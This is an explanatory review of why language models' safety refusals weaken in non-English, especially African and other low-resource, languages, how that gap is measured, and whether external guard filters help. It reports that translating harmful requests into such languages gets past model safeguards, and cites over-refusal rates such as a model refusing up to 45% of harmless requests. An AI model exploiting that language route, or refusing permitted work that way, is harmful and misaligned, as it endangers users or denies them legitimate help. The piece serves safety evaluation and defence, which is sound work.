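# Why a Language Model May Not See Its Own Safety Weaknesses Outside English, and Whether External Filters Can Compensate

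## What does it mean for a model to be blind to a weakness in another language?

A language model is a computer program that generates text, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers build it with deep learning rather than by writing rules for its behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes deep learning as learning from examples: a network of simple processing units produces an output, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, called weights. A model uses the same weights for every language, so any difference between its behaviour in English and in Swahili comes from how those weights respond to different text.

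### Training and refusal

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the longest stage, the model learns to predict how a passage continues, using an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. It learns grammar, facts and writing styles, along with some knowledge that could help a person do harm. Later, in safety training, developers teach the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and the developer trains the model on the ratings. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, an interim volume of the same international assessment, warn that such feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. The feedback also depends on which languages the raters can read.

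The harmful refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Neither rate is enough to judge a model by itself, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect harmful refusal rate but be useless. The cross-lingual safety gap is the difference in these rates between English and another language for requests with the same meaning. Researchers have measured such a gap many times.

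English dominates every stage. Developers rarely publish the language mix of their pre-training text, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimated it by having each model generate 100,000 passages with no prompt and counting the languages that came out. For Llama 2, whose developer did publish the mix, the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the published one. English made up 43.0% of the paper's sample of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers draw on. It made up an estimated 92.3% of the pre-training text for Meta's Llama 3.1, 74.9% for Google's Gemma 3 and 73.4% for Alibaba's Qwen 3, where Chinese made up most of the rest. Russian made up 9.8% of the web sample but an estimated 0.4% of Llama 3.1's pre-training text. The web sample is itself skewed toward English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability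 Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) puts English at about 42% of Common Crawl pages but 18.5% of the world's speakers, and Arabic at 0.7% of pages but 4.1% of speakers.

Safety training adds a second skew. It needs preference data, meaning responses that people have compared and marked as better or worse. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists the shortage of such data from native speakers among the causes of weak safety outside English. Developers' own reports also suggest a skew. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 top-ranked models that came with a technical report. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language. Developers may do such work without reporting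 it, and the count dates from May 2025.

Safety research that might expose the problem also focuses mostly on English. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that English was studied almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. In about half of the English-only safety papers, the researchers did not state which language they had tested.

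### High- and low-resource languages

Researchers call a language high-, medium- or low-resource depending on how much text is available for training. Because the real training mix is usually secret, they often grade languages by their share of Common Crawl. Common Crawl computes that share by running an automatic detector on its web pages and recording each page's main language. The detector distinguishes 160 languages, so thousands of smaller languages have no measured share.

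Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, grade languages by their share of text on the web, with dividing lines at 1% and 0.1%. English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese and Japanese are above 1%. Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi and Persian fall between the two lines, and Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba fall below 0.1%. Because the grades reflect only web text, Dutch ranks above Hindi, which has many times as many speakers.

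Aziz and colleagues themselves call the measure a coarse proxy, and other researchers divide the scale differently. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) notes that the field has no consistent definition of a low-resource language. Two papers that report a result for "low-resource languages" may therefore have tested quite different languages, so it is worth checking which ones each paper covers.

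### External filters

An external filter is any system outside the model that checks the model's input or output and can block it. Many current filters are guard models, which are language models or classifiers trained to label requests or responses as safe or unsafe.

A filter can be placed before the model, after it, or both. An input filter reads the request first and can block it before the model generates anything, but it has no information about the response. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, a report on a guard model they built, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) describe an innocent question about how toxic a pesticide is. The answer begins harmlessly but, several paragraphs in, turns into instructions for making a poison, which no check on the request could have caught. Conversely, an input filter would probably block a question about arson techniques even when the model would have answered safely,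 by explaining how investigators examine a fire.

An output filter reads the response, normally together with the request, because whether a sentence is dangerous can depend on the question it answers. It can wait for the whole response, which delays the user, or score the text piece by piece as the model produces it, before it is clear where the response is heading. A filter that receives the response can still fail to take it into account. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of their guard on pairs in which one request had both a safe and an unsafe response. It labelled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, because it had learned to judge the request and largely ignore the response. They needed a second round of training to correct this.

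Unlike retraining, adding a filter leaves the model's weights unchanged. The filter controls which prompts reach the model and which responses reach the user, but the model still responds to the prompts it receives as it did before. A company can therefore add a filter to a model whose weights it can't access. However, anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has released, can run it without a filter.

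Bengio and colleagues describe filters as one layer of defence-in-depth, a strategy in which a later safeguard may stop what an earlier one missed. The strategy works best when the layers fail on different inputs. A guard model is also trained on some mix of languages, and if that mix is mostly English, it may miss the same harmful Yoruba request that the model it protects failed to refuse.

### Measuring a filter

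Suppose that a filter checks 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The counts here are invented.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, 70 of 115, or about 61%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

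$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the example it comes to about 0.65.

Researchers like F1 because it lets them rank filters quickly, but it hides which kind of error a filter makes. *SingGuard* (2026) compares several guard models on PolyGuardPrompts, a test set in many languages. Meta's Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.72 on the requests. Its precision was 0.96 and its recall 0.58, so almost everything it flagged was harmful, but it missed about 42 of every 100 harmful requests. A filter with those two figures swapped would have the same F1, but it would catch nearly all harmful requests, and about two in five of the requests it flagged would be harmless.

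F1 also changes with the share of requests that are harmful. If the invented filter kept the same recall and false positive rate but received 10,000 requests, including the same 100 harmful ones, it would flag 495 harmless requests and its F1 would drop to about 0.21. Recall and the false positive rate are therefore better than F1 for comparing languages.

### Three meanings of "blind"

A model might refuse a harmful request in English but answer the same request in Yoruba. Calling the model blind to this weakness could mean three different things: that it does not recognise the harm in Yoruba (recognition failure), that it recognises the harm but does not act on it (action failure), or that it cannot report that it behaves worse in Yoruba (self-report failure).

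In a recognition failure, nothing in the model's internal processing marks the Yoruba request as harmful. The response cannot establish this, since, as Aziz and colleagues point out, recognition failure and action failure look identical from outside. The evidence has to come from the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. Researchers average the activations for a set of harmful requests ($\mu_H$) and for a set of harmless ones ($\mu_N$), and take the direction that leads from the second average to the first:

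$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}$$

A harmfulness direction is a direction in the model's activation space, and the further a request's activations lie along it, the higher the request's harmfulness score. If a direction computed from high-resource languages also separates harmful from harmless requests in Yoruba, the model has the information it needs to tell them apart. If it doesn't, a recognition failure is more likely but not certain, because the model could encode harm in Yoruba along a different direction. Fixing a true recognition failure normally requires training the model on more text in that language.

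Sometimes the model has not understood the request at all. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four smaller models could identify the aim of 99.2% of requests in English but only 10.0 to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. A model that misunderstands a request often gives a useless answer. A grader who looks only for harmful content will mark that answer as safe, so a harmless response is weak evidence that the model refused.

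In an action failure, by contrast, the model's activations separate the harmful request from harmless ones, but the model still does not refuse. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that recognising harm and refusing were separate steps in one multilingual model, which it tested in English and several Indian languages. Harm became readable in the middle layers, along nearly the same direction in every language. The change that accompanied a refusal was largest in the late layers and almost at right angles to the harm direction, so detection could be even across languages while refusal was not. To show an action failure, researchers need to find both the separation in the activations and the missing refusal. Preferably, they would also strengthen the harmfulness direction artificially and test whether the model starts to refuse. The remedy can be much lighter than new training. Aziz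 and colleagues argue that a small set of examples in the target language can be enough to recalibrate the existing signal, at least for someone with access to the model's activations.

Self-report failure occurs when a model describes itself incorrectly. A chatbot has no log of its past conversations in Yoruba to consult, so when a user asks whether it is less safe in that language, it generates an answer as it would to any other question, and the answer may be wrong. Researchers can test for this by comparing what a model says about its behavior with what it does. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then put the same request to them in a fresh conversation. The predictions were right 80.0 to 95.7% of the time. Gondil did not compare languages, so these figures don't show how well models predict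 their behavior in Yoruba, but the same procedure would work there.

There is some reason to doubt that a model can reliably report which languages it is less safe in. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked five models which languages they supported, using 20 different phrasings. Llama 4 Maverick listed anywhere from one language to 183, depending on the phrasing. That question concerns ability, and safety may differ, but a model that answers so inconsistently about which languages it can write is an unreliable source on where it is less safe.

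More training in Yoruba would not necessarily fix a self-report failure, and fixing it would not make the model safer. A developer could measure how often the model refuses harmful requests in each language and put the figures into its standing instructions. The model could then describe its weakness accurately and still answer the harmful requests. An external filter can block a harmful response whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and answered anyway, as long as the filter can detect the harm in Yoruba. However, it does not make the model's self-reports more accurate. Accurate self-reports matter mainly to an operator who uses them, rather than direct tests in each language, to decide which languages need a filter.

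## How much weaker is safety outside English in current models?

Researchers first measured the gap in 2023. Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages, and found that low-resource languages were about three times as likely as high-resource ones to draw harmful content. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that this held even for people who asked in their own language without trying to get around a safeguard. Wang and colleagues tested four widely used models on another set they built, XSafety. All four gave unsafe answers more often in every other language tested than in English, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024). Bengali, Hindi, Japanese and Arabic were among the worst. The worst languages were generally those with the least text in the models' pre-training data, although Japanese has plenty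 of text on the web. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that harmful requests got past GPT-4's safeguards less than 1% of the time in English and 79% of the time in low-resource languages taken together.

The largest developers' newer models do far better on the same kind of test. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated MultiJail on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, results in other languages were within about one percentage point of those in English. However, MultiJail covers only ten languages, and its requests have been public since 2023, so developers could have trained their models on them. Wider tests from 2026 still show large gaps in many models.

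### Ten models in 79 languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Of the requests that a model answered safely in English, it answered an average of 21.9% to 44.4% unsafely in the other languages, depending on the model.

These percentages are easy to misread. Suppose that a model receives 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Yoruba, with these invented results:

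| | Unsafe in Yoruba | Safe in Yoruba | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Unsafe in English | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Migone's measure leaves out the bottom row, because those 20 requests draw a harmful answer without any change of language. It is the probability of an unsafe answer in Yoruba, given a safe one in English:

$$P(\text{unsafe in Yoruba} \mid \text{safe in English}) = \frac{24}{80} = 30\%$$

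The cross-lingual safety gap is the difference between the unsafe answer rates in two languages, measured over all 100 requests. The model gave 36 unsafe answers in Yoruba and 20 in English, so the gap is 16 percentage points. The conditional rate is much higher, partly because it leaves out the 8 requests that got unsafe answers in English but safe ones in Yoruba.

A model can also answer the same request differently on different occasions, even in the same language. A model that answered one in five requests unsafely at random, in every language, would be equally safe in all of them but still have a conditional rate of 20%. A rate of 21.9% therefore doesn't mean that a model is 21.9 percentage points less safe outside English. Sending every request twice in English would show how much of the rate comes from chance.

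Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), which appears to be an earlier account of the same study, reports how much the share of unsafe answers rose outside English. The increase was 20 to 25 percentage points in the worst-affected models, about 15 in a middle group and 6 to 9 in another. In a last group it was less than 6, but only because those models already answered many harmful requests in English, so a small gap does not by itself show that a model is safe.

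The study does not establish which model is best. Migone calculated the conditional rate under three schemes, each meant to estimate the same quantity from the same responses, and nine of the ten models changed rank. One likely reason is that conditioning on English tests each model on a different set of requests. Suppose one model answers 95 of 100 requests safely in English and another answers only 60. The weaker model's 60 are probably the most blatant requests, which are the easiest to refuse in any language, while the stronger model must also handle many harder ones safely in other languages. Scoring both models only on the requests that both answered safely in English would remove that disadvantage and could reverse their order. A company choosing a model for Hausa speakers shouldn't rely on a ranking that depends on the scoring method.

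The translations are also a problem, because Welo Data produced the 78 versions of each request with commercial machine translation and people checked only some of them. If a translation garbles a request, the model is answering a different question, and an unsafe or useless answer is weak evidence about its safety training. Failures were concentrated in certain language families, and the pattern was broadly similar across models. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60 to 90% higher in the Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo families, both African, than in low-resource Indo-European languages. (If a model answered 30% of requests unsafely in the Indo-European group, the figure for the African families would be roughly 41 to 45%.) Migone acknowledges that this shared pattern is confounded with translation quality, because the languages with the most failures may be those the translation system handles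 worst.

Broken translations are a weaker explanation for differences between models, because all ten received the same text. Migone found that the ordering of language families varied significantly from model to model, even after every control in the study. So there is fairly good evidence of real differences in how models handle these languages, but it is less certain which languages are worst.

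Welo Data, the source of these results, has a commercial interest in them. It is a division of the translation company Welocalize and supplies the kind of multilingual training data a developer would need to close the gap. Its 2025 account calls the failures a "global security risk" and ends by offering the company's services. Migone's 2026 paper is more careful, and its warnings about translation and ranking do little to help sell those services. The models are also probably at least a year old, since the first results were announced in November 2025 (Welo Data, 2025).

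### Safety and fluency in ten African languages

A smaller study, *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), dealt with the translation problem more thoroughly. It covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. A language model wrote scenarios set in the countries where people speak these languages, and three native speakers rated each scenario for realism and cultural accuracy. The model then wrote two harmless and two harmful requests for each scenario, and native speakers corrected machine translations of the requests. The English and translated requests describe the same African situations, so comparing them changes the language but not the setting.

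GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, graded 2,500 responses from each of ten models. It gave each response two scores out of 100, one for how well it handled safety and risk and one for the quality of its language. The scores below are averages. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Difference | Language quality, African languages |
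|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 2.1 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 5.1 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 19.0 | 46.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 77.4 | 55.1 | 22.3 | 46.3 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 70.0 | 50.6 | 19.4 | 39.7 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 79.6 | 49.0 | 30.6 | 35.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 66.9 | 47.1 | 19.8 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.2 | 46.3 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 42.0 | 16.4 |
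| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 43.8 | 8.4 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 2.1 points lower on safety in the African languages than in English, while Meta's much older Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.8 points lower. English scores were a poor predictor of scores in the African languages. Qwen3.5 4B, AfriqueQwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were within two points of one another in English, but scored 36.0, 55.1 and 32.2 in the African languages. The AfriqueQwen models are adapted to African languages, and this seems to have helped. The 4B version scored 14.6 points higher than the ordinary Qwen3.5 4B in those languages, although it scored 8 points lower in English.

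The judge graded how appropriate each response was, and the test includes harmless requests, so these scores are not refusal rates. Llama's 32.2, for example, doesn't mean that it answered 68% of harmful requests. The judge comes from the same family as Luna, the top-scoring model, and may have favoured it. That would affect Luna's scores in both languages, though, and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash also had a small gap between them.

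The language quality scores in the last column matter for interpreting the rest. Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.1 in English and 8.4 in the African languages, so much of what it produced in those languages was barely usable. Azime and colleagues found many cases of what they call incidental non-assistance, in which a model fails to help with a harmful request because its response is garbled, incomplete or beside the point. For example, if someone asks in Wolof how to forge a document and the model produces three broken sentences that mostly repeat the question, the person learns nothing harmful, but the model hasn't refused.

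Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same thing using a different method in *TukaBench*, another test in African languages. They classified each response as a refusal, a harmful answer or a deflection, in which the model never really engaged with the request. Moving from English to African languages mainly increased deflections. Refusals generally became rarer, while harmful answers became more common in some models and less common in others. A count of harmful answers alone would make some of these models look just as safe as in English, even though they refused less often.

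Safety that depends on poor language skills may not last. If a developer improves a model's Wolof without teaching it to refuse in Wolof, the next version could competently fulfill the request for a forged document. Akinode and colleagues found that failures fell from one generation to the next within model families, which is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that safety has so far improved along with fluency.

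### Four chatbots in Persian

The tests described so far mostly measure whether a model helps with something dangerous. A model can also answer a prejudiced question differently in two languages without refusing in either. In July 2026 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published *Lost in Translation*, which compares chatbots' answers in English and Persian. Persian is a medium-resource language, with far more text online than Wolof or Twi.

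ADL tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 between March 9 and 30, 2026, while the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. The researchers wrote eight questions about the war and antisemitism that a user who had come across conspiracy theories might ask. They asked each chatbot every question ten times in each language. ADL concluded that all four were less likely to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian.

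One question used a derogatory Persian adjective for supposedly Jewish behaviour to describe US policy. Gemini consistently identified the term as antisemitic in English, but in Persian it usually analysed national interests and military strategy and rarely mentioned antisemitism. Another question asked whether President Trump was acting as a puppet for the Jews. Grok's English answers firmly rejected the idea, but one of its Persian answers said Trump was not a puppet "in the strictest sense". The Persian answers were also shorter and less current. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in Persian. Some of Gemini's Persian answers discussed the war as a future possibility, although it had already begun.

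ADL distinguishes between failing to recognise a prejudiced premise and knowing less. The adjective is common in everyday Persian, and people criticise it less often in Persian text than in English text, so a model trained on Persian text may treat it as an ordinary word. The missing links and outdated information, which have nothing to do with culture, suggest that Persian speakers were getting a worse product in general, including weaker safety.

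The ADL report is weaker evidence than the numerical studies. It gives no failure rate for any chatbot, so readers can't tell whether Gemini's gap was larger than Claude's. The researchers read the Persian answers mostly in machine translation, which can soften or sharpen a sentence, and a native speaker reviewed only 20 of them. The report also gives the total as 800 responses, but eight questions, four chatbots, two languages and ten repetitions make 640. Still, translation errors can't explain the missing links, and the quoted examples differ in substance as well as tone. The examples also come from chatbots made by companies whose newer models show almost no gap on MultiJail, so a model can refuse dangerous requests equally well in two languages and still handle prejudice worse in one.

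### The largest gaps

Small open-weight models have the largest measured gaps, and Llama 3.1 8B is the most thoroughly documented. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), it refused 97.5% of 200 harmful requests in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. The drop from English was statistically significant in 9 of the 11 other languages. The model almost always answered in the language of the request rather than English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a smaller gap on a different set of requests. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English requests and 35 unsafe answers (9.3%) to 375 requests in five other languages. A small guard model graded these answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked its verdicts on the Yoruba ones.

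A model can also get worse outside English by refusing too many harmless requests. The other model in the Turkish and Bengali comparison refused harmful requests about equally often in every language, but it refused 6.4% of harmless requests in English and 13.0 to 23.7% in the other languages.

Newer open models are also less safe outside English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested leading open models in dozens of languages. Olmo, Gemma and two versions of Apertus gave harmful answers to translated requests 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as to the English originals. Some models that resisted harmful requests well also refused many harmless ones. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, refused 32 to 45% of the harmless requests. Qwen3.5 27B was one of the few models with a low rate of harmful answers that did not refuse many harmless requests, at least on one of the two sets of requests.

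The best commercial models have the smallest gaps. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models from 0 to 1 on 670 English requests and on a full set with 670 requests in each of four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 in English to 0.53 on the full set. Including English in the full set understates the gap. Gemini's average across the other three languages was about 0.49, which is about 0.16 below its English score. Two DeepSeek models scored slightly higher on the full set than in English, and Mistral Large's two scores were also close, but all three models scored low on both sets. The DeepSeek models scored no more than 0.52 and Mistral Large no more than 0.20.

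If a model scores perfectly in both languages, the test was too easy to reveal a difference. Testers also usually reach a commercial model through the company's own service, so they measure the model together with any safeguards around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards against certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If Fable refused such a request in Yoruba, an outside tester might not know whether the model or a safeguard had blocked it. A near-zero gap in a commercial service is therefore weak evidence that the underlying model has no weakness.

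The largest gaps tend to be in languages with little available text, particularly African ones. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a report by governments' AI safety institutes, found that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against attempts to bypass them. The institutes tested two older open models in ten languages, and people checked the automated grades. Akinode and colleagues found that, among African languages written in the Latin alphabet, models gave fewer harmful answers and fewer deflections in those with more resources. Results were most consistent in Swahili, the best resourced of these languages.

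However, models are not always less safe in languages with less text on the web. Llama 3.1 8B did worse in Turkish than in Bengali, which has less web text. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six older models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, which takes much of its vocabulary from English. GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers to 18% of requests in English and 41% in Yoruba, the largest increase in the study. For Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, the notable increase was in Pidgin, at 15 percentage points. Some of the apparent safety in Yoruba came from models not understanding the request. If a model understands a language well enough to answer but has not learned to refuse in it, it may be more dangerous there than in a language it barely understands.

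## How much of the measured gap is real?

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of harmful requests in English and 31% in Swahili. The model may be less safe in Swahili, but the raw failure rates also depend on how safe the model is in general, how hard the requests are to refuse, how the model handles the language, how good the translations are, and how accurately the judge grades the answers. In most studies, the judge is itself a language model, called an LLM judge. A bad translation or an unreliable judge can produce a gap where none exists, or hide a real one.

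### Separating the causes

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these influences with item response theory, a method from educational testing. A raw exam mark can be high because the student is strong or because the questions are easy. Item response theory estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the full record of who answered which questions correctly. Here the students are language models, the questions are harmful requests, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

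The Stanford researchers used the 315 requests in MultiJail, each in English and nine other languages. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four levels of output randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, producing about 1.9 million responses. Many of the models were small or fast versions, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than their developers' strongest.

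The probability that model $j$ responds safely to request $i$ in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first inner bracket is the model's safety in that language, and the second is how hard it is to respond safely to that request. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. The values below are invented.

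| Symbol | What it measures | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | The model's general safety | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| $\delta$ | How much safer (or, if negative, less safe) this model is in this language | 0 | −0.3 |
| $\beta$ | Difficulty of the request in English | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\gamma$ | Extra difficulty of the language, for all models and requests | 0 | 0.2 |
| $\tau$ | Extra difficulty of this request in this language | 0 | 0.6 |
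| $\alpha$ | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | 2 | 2 |

English is the reference language, so its $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are zero by definition. The two probabilities are

$$\text{English: } \sigma(2 \times [2.0 - 0.5]) = \sigma(3.0) \approx 95\%$$

$$\text{Swahili: } \sigma(2 \times [1.7 - 1.3]) = \sigma(0.8) \approx 69\%$$

These are the failure rates of 5% and 31% from the start of the section. Suppose $\tau$ was 0.6 only because of a bad translation. With a good translation, $\tau$ would be zero, and the probability of a safe response in Swahili would be $\sigma(2.0)$, or 88%. The gap would shrink from 26 percentage points to 7.

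The data alone can't determine all these values. Adding 1 to Swahili's $\gamma$ and subtracting 1 from every Swahili $\tau$ leaves the predictions unchanged, so the method needs some requests that are equally hard in every language. Zhang and colleagues picked the 40 whose difficulty seemed to vary least and held their $\tau$ close to zero. In tests on simulated data, this selection worked well when equal numbers of requests were harder and easier outside English. When half of all requests were harder and none were easier, 60% of the requests it picked were harder ones, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random. The division between $\gamma$ and $\tau$ is therefore less certain than the total difference between two languages.

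The equation predicts responses well. The researchers held back a random fifth of the data, fitted the equation to the rest, and repeated this five times. Given one safe and one unsafe response from the held-back data, the equation assigned the safe one a higher probability of being safe about 94% of the time. Without $\tau$ the figure was 89%, so some requests consistently get safer or less safe responses in particular languages. But a mistranslation would also have a consistent effect, so this doesn't show that the differences come from the models.

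### Translation errors

Three native speakers rated 945 of the translated requests, covering Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, together 11% of the total. Zhang and colleagues also scored the translations in all nine languages with automatic quality measures. Better translations had slightly lower $\tau$, but the correlation was only about −0.10, so translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in $\tau$.

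A few bad translations still had very large effects. Based on native speakers' ratings, six of the 50 most extreme values of $\tau$ involved severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. In Bengali, a request about how to hot-wire a car became a question about how to warm one, and in another request "drugs" became "medicine". Models were more willing to answer these milder questions, and the judge still marked many of the answers as unsafe, so the errors made the models look worse in Bengali than they were. The hot-wiring request accounts for seven of the 15 largest values of $\tau$, each in a different language. Its Thai version was not among the six severe mistranslations, so translation does not explain every outlier.

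Culture may explain some of the others. The native speakers examined 30 requests that had extreme values of $\tau$ despite a perfect translation, and judged that 12 involved an idea or framing that did not carry over. One was a request for a US senator's Social Security number, an identifier that has no direct equivalent in some countries. With so few cases, culture is only a plausible cause.

The 1% figure applies only to $\tau$, which is what remains after $\gamma$ has absorbed any difficulty common to the whole language. It therefore doesn't measure how much of the gap between English and another language comes from translation. If every Javanese translation were slightly clumsy, the effect would go into $\gamma$, and comparing Javanese requests with one another would not reveal it. The automatic measures also correlate only weakly with the native speakers' ratings, averaging 0.29 in Bengali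 and 0.09 in Chinese.

Other test sets have similar faults, some of which widen the measured gap while others narrow it. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* found that 274 of the supposedly translated items it checked (1.2%) were still in English. Items like these make a model look more consistent across languages than it is, and the researchers excluded them from their comparisons. They also had a language model label each request as harmful or harmless. Of the requests it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% harmless in translation. Most of that is probably the labeller's own error, since it agreed with the original labels on only 88.7% of the English requests. Its agreement was at most 3.5 points lower on the translations, and that drop is a better rough guide to how often translation changed the meaning.

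The labels on harmless requests can be wrong too. For *How I Aligned Your Model*, safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. A model may have been right to refuse the disputed requests, so the high over-refusal rates from that test are probably overstated. MultiJail has the opposite fault, in that it can credit a model with safety for refusing a harmless request. An LLM judge rated 45 of its 315 supposedly harmful requests as harmless or mostly so, including one about how to stop criminals from using a stolen card number.

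### Reliability of LLM judges

The equation has no term for the judge, so any grading error that varies by language ends up in $\delta$, $\gamma$ or $\tau$. Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's answers is truly unsafe. The rate that a judge reports is then

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{recall} \times p + \text{false positive rate} \times (1 - p)$$

If the judge's recall or false positive rate differs between English and Yoruba, the measured rates will differ even when the model is equally safe in both.

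This is a serious problem for *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, the small study from September 2026 that found no unsafe answers in English and 9.3% in five other languages. Its judge was Llama Guard 3 1B, a guard model with only about a billion weights. If that judge made no false positives in English but wrongly flagged 9.3% of safe answers in the other languages, the true gap could be zero. The study did not check for this. It did check the translations, and no language's rate moved by more than 2.4 percentage points when it kept only requests on which two translation systems roughly agreed. The highest rates were also based on very few answers. In Yoruba, the judge flagged 6 of 25 answers to requests that came with background text (24%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 43.4%). The finding agrees with larger studies of the same model but would not be convincing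 without them.

Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people or other judges. Simple agreement can mislead when most answers are safe. Two judges that each labelled 95% of answers safe at random would agree on 90.5% of them. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

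Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as their judge, and two of them graded 300 answers by hand to check it. Average kappa was 0.96 in English, 1.0 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, and 0.73 to 0.74 in Bengali, Chinese and Javanese. Agreement was good, but each language had only 30 answers, so one or two disagreements could change its kappa a lot. The graders also relied on Google Translate in six of the languages. On a larger set of 9,450 answers, three LLM judges from different companies agreed least in Javanese, with a kappa of 0.66, and most in Korean, with 0.80, compared with 0.78 in English. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge raised GPT-4o mini's overall failure rate from 6.6% to 9.7%. A stricter judge need not change the gap between languages if it is equally strict in all of them.

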